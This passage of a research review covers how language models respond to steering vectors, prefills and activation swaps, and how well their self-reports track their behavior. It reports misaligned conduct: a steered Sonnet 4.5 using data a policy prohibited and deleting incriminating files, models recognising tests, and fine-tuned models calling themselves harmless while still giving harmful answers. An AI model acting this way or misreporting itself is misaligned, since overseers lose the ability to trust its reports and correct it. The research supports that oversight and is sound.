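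Some evidence counts against general damage. Suppressing the same vectors did not lower Opus 4.6's performance on two sets of biology questions. In one audit, the steered Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained that a policy prohibited using certain data, then used the data anyway, so it had not forgotten the rule. But in another scenario it deleted incriminating files without any visible reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning there.

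The best way around the problem is to look at behavior without steering. Anthropic checked whether the activity of four of the SAE features predicted which of 1,000 answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 would be misaligned. It predicted them slightly better than chance, even among answers that never mentioned a test. Steering damage can't explain that result, but it is only a weak correlation.

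If models become better at detecting steering, steering could also undermine the experiment by giving the model another sign that it is being tested. Neither system card reports a check for this. Tests that the model doesn't recognize as tests would avoid both problems, and Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 experiments that it needs more realistic tests.

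## Do overridden models describe their own behavior accurately?

A model can describe itself accurately without detecting an override. For example, if steering makes a model reckless and the model then describes itself as reckless, its self-report is correct.

Accuracy also depends on the question, and models often answer one of the following well and another badly. "Did you mean to say that?" is about where one reply came from, and "Was your reply altered?" is about outside interference. "What do you tend to do?" is about habits, and researchers can check the answer by counting what the model does.

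### Disowning a forced word

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether Claude models could tell if they had meant to say a word. He showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

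A model could reach that verdict by working out from the sentence alone what it would have said, or by checking its activations from before the reply, which contain something like a plan for the next word. Lindsey tested this by adding the vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the forced word, and leaving the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 was then less likely to deny intending the word. It tended to accept "bread" as intended and make up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strained that the model retracted it.

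Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words. He also injected vectors for other words to rule out a general disturbance, and injected the matching vector after the forced word instead of before it to rule out a bias toward "bread". Neither control had the same effect. The model's verdict was most sensitive to injections slightly past the middle of the network, while detection of injected concepts worked best about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

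Opus 4.1 therefore judges its intentions at least partly from a record of its earlier activations, and an override can falsify that record. A prefill changes the words but not the activations before them, leaving a mismatch the model can detect. A steering vector that stays on changes both. Lindsey's result suggests that a steered model will usually say it intended its answers, although his experiment used forced words, not ordinary steered answers.

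Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer (a prefill). After the model had chosen a food freely, they replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. The model then reported a prefill, though there had been none. The swap had this effect in all eight subject areas they tried.

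The reverse also worked. When the researchers prefilled an answer about haggis, the model usually noticed, but swapping in stored activations from a request about haggis made the forced text look planned to the model. Before the swap, the probability that the model reported a prefill ranged from 56% to 99% across five subject areas. Afterward, it was under 1% in four areas and 16% in the fifth. The swap still worked when made after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare its plan with the text only when someone asks.

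### Noticing that text has changed

Models rarely report tampering unprompted. In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), software swapped a word in the output of 19 models. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies flagged a problem, but fewer than 0.1% overall stated that a word had been substituted. Some replies explained the word as a typo or as the model's own playful choice. Evidently, a model can explain its words wrongly even when nobody has altered its activations.

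Models detect overrides more often when asked about them directly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected everyday choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, on which each model had a stable preference. They inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer into its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, then asked the model whether it had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. With the most effective prompting, it flagged 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

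Much of models' ability to recognize their own work seems to rest on superficial clues. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim authorship of successful work than failed work, regardless of who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Some transcripts contained hidden formatting tags left by the testing software. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text, and removing them changed its answers considerably. A correct answer about authorship may therefore reflect the text's style or quality rather than any memory of writing it.

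### Claiming forced harmful replies

Whether a model claims a forced reply as its own matters most when the reply is harmful, because a developer might hope that a compromised model would at least report the tampering afterward. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using Lindsey's question about intent. When a prefill had changed whether a model refused a request, the models answered in 25.3% of cases on average that they had intended the forced reply.

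Some models claim almost any reply, so the researchers also measured a recognition gap:

recognition gap = share of natural replies claimed − share of forced replies claimed

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74 points, but still claimed 12.7% of its forced replies. The gap was small or negative in the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

The reasons models gave for disowning a reply suggest that they were often judging its content instead of its origin. Llama models mostly cited their policies, and Gemma models mostly blamed a failure of their safety protocols. Qwen models mostly just denied having intended the reply, but the gap in these models vanished when the forced text was harmless and unrelated to the request, which suggests that they were judging content too. In the Gemma models, the gap was at least as large with harmless text as before, so content can't fully explain it.

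When asked about tampering instead, Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters denied it almost every time, whether or not it had happened. So a Qwen model could correctly deny that it had meant a reply, then wrongly deny that anyone had interfered. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did distinguish between tampering and no tampering, with gaps of 24 and 27 points.

If models recognize forced replies by their harmfulness, removing the refusal direction should make recognition worse. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim tested this on six models, and the gap for intent shrank to within 6 points of zero in all of them. In four, the edited model claimed more of its forced replies. However, removing random directions also narrowed the gap in the four smaller models, and in Qwen3-14B it did so by about as much as removing the refusal direction. The two edits differed most clearly in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap was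 about 18 points after removing random directions and 2 after removing the refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction also makes that model better at detecting injected concepts, so one override can improve one kind of self-report and damage another.

LoRA training on the question about intent improved the models' answers to that question, widening the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. It didn't improve their answers to the question about tampering, where the gap in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 12.7 points to at most 5.3. The training also made most of the models more likely to go along with forced harmful openings, by up to 29 points.

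### Habits learned from examples

Fine-tuned models can describe themselves more accurately when the question is about their habits. Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025 that models trained to choose risky options could describe themselves as risk-seeking without being trained to describe themselves. Macar and colleagues mention another example, a model trained on insecure code that could state, "The code I write is insecure." Researchers call this behavioral self-awareness.

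Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that lets a model describe its own learned behavior. They taught models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to maneuver a user into saying a secret word. They compared ordinary LoRA with a rank-1 LoRA in a single layer, which can change that layer's output along only one direction. They also tried two kinds of steering vector, one extracted from the changes LoRA makes to activations and one trained directly on the examples. The table shows how often the model's answers about itself matched the learned behavior.

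| Learned behavior | LoRA, rank 32, all layers | LoRA, rank 1, one layer | Vector extracted from LoRA | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking financial risks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

These results show that a constant vector can change both a model's behavior and its description of that behavior. This contradicts the idea that training gives a model an accurate self-description while an override leaves the old one in place. Macar and colleagues point to related evidence that self-knowledge sometimes persists when fine-tuning changes only a bias vector, which amounts to steering built into the model.

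It's less clear that the models examine themselves. Wang and colleagues took the vector that LoRA training added to Gemma 3 12B to make it choose safe options, and checked which words the vector made more likely. These included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. A push toward the concept of caution would make a model choose safe options and also answer "safety" when asked what it prefers. The self-report would be accurate because the same push causes both the choices and the answer.

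The separation between tasks fits this explanation. Bozoukov's group found that vectors for risk-taking and insecure code had little in common, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Steering a model with a risk vector made it describe its code as insecure at most 22% of the time. If models had a general mechanism for self-examination, one might expect more overlap.

A single push that shifts both behavior and self-reports should also fail to make those reports accurate when the behavior depends on a trigger, since the model would have to report a rule and not just a tendency. Wang's group found this when they taught Gemma to take risks only after a trigger. Neither LoRA nor a trained vector made the model report the trigger, and both trained versions did worse than the original model on questions about it.

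In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński describe a partial remedy. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B to have seven hidden behaviors, such as replying in French after a rare string of characters. They computed an averaged-difference vector for each behavior from the model's training prompts and neutral prompts. They then trained a second LoRA to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answered general questions about itself. All seven behaviors appeared in the resulting self-reports, and a random direction produced no such reports.

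Kutsyk and Zieliński also tried applying the same ingredients through steering, without training the second LoRA, but this failed on the one dataset they tested. Training therefore had an advantage over an override in this case. However, the second LoRA was trained on replies that began by admitting something unusual, which may encourage a model to invent habits, and some of its reports were false.

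### When descriptions and actions disagree

Other steering vectors change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026) compared vectors from several sources. Vectors for a risk-taking disposition changed the model's questionnaire answers by more than a control in 31 of 40 comparisons, but they didn't reliably change its choices. Vectors made from the model's own choices changed its later choices but had only weak and inconsistent effects on its questionnaire answers. Vectors made from task instructions usually changed both.

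A developer who asks a steered model whether the steering worked could therefore accept a useless vector or discard one that works. The methods ranked similarly when the researchers used prompts, so the mismatch isn't specific to steering. Vectors from a model's own choices barely changed its self-description here, but vectors that Bozoukov's group trained on choices changed it completely, which is harder to explain. Training may find a direction that represents risk in general, while the other vectors may capture something that matters only when the model is choosing.

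Some self-reports barely change with the model's state because training has taught the model a stock answer. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes steering OLMo-2-32B toward positive or negative valence (roughly, good or bad feeling) and giving it a tool that removed the steering. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7% under random directions and 4% to 5% under positive steering. In one of these turns, it also wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences. Its actions revealed more about the steering than its words did, though this doesn't show that the model feels anything. Stated confidence can also mislead. The abliterated Gemma model reported less confidence, but its decisions stayed just as stable.

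### Do self-reports keep up with changed behavior?

Self-reports are a poor guide to behavior even without an override. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would misbehave or make mistakes in different situations, for example by abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. Across nine sets of tests, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual behavior. Showing each model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with the model's behavior just as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it more strongly (0.35).

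The models also predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. If a model's self-report mostly describes a typical assistant, any intervention that makes the model less typical should make the report less accurate, whether it changes weights or activations.

This doesn't contradict behavioral self-awareness, because the tasks differ. Bozoukov's models had to name one habit they had learned in training, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's had to predict which of many situations would trigger a behavior. The newest models Blandfort and Pawar tested weren't significantly better at this prediction than smaller ones.

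A model's self-reports can reflect a large change in its behavior but later overstate its recovery. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on the correct answers. After the first stage, the models' measured harmfulness averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. After the second stage, their ratings fell to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The largest model had mostly recovered, at 0.18, but the two smaller ones described themselves as nearly harmless while still giving harmful answers.

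The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, because the harmfulness score used only the worst of ten answers to each question. The high ratings after the first stage are also ambiguous, because a model that has learned to answer trivia wrongly might also answer wrongly when asked whether it is good or evil. This objection doesn't apply to the models Vaugrante and colleagues trained on insecure code, which averaged 0.39 for harmfulness and rated themselves at 0.36.

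Developers can train models to describe themselves better, but the training may also change how the models behave. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behavior, the models got better at narrow predictions, but their behavior also shifted, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. *Looking Inward* (2024) had reported, more encouragingly, that models trained to predict their own behavior adjust their predictions when that behavior changes.

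Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, identify a condition under which explanations do keep up. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without some part of the prompt, such as a hint from the user. The correct explanations came from the original model and stayed fixed throughout training. A second term in the training loss discouraged the model from changing its ordinary answers:

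loss = error in explanations + λ · KL(original model ‖ current model)

The model's behavior drifted a little anyway. Where the old explanation no longer fit, the trained model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments, and 63% for refusals. Without the second term, behavior drifted further and the explanations fit the original model better than the current one. In further tests with hints, explanations followed current behavior only when at least about 70% of the training explanations were still true of the model.

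The model could also explain behavior it had learned separately. Guo's group taught it answers to nonsense questions without explaining any of the answers, and it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions 90.5% of the time.

All of these behavioral changes came from training, but one experiment suggests that the same models might also describe themselves accurately under an override. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt's run into another's, one layer and token at a time. Copies that shifted the model's answer usually shifted its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the second term. However, the model had produced the copied activations itself, and many steering vectors push a model much further from its natural states. Each model had also learned to explain only one kind of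 influence on its answers.
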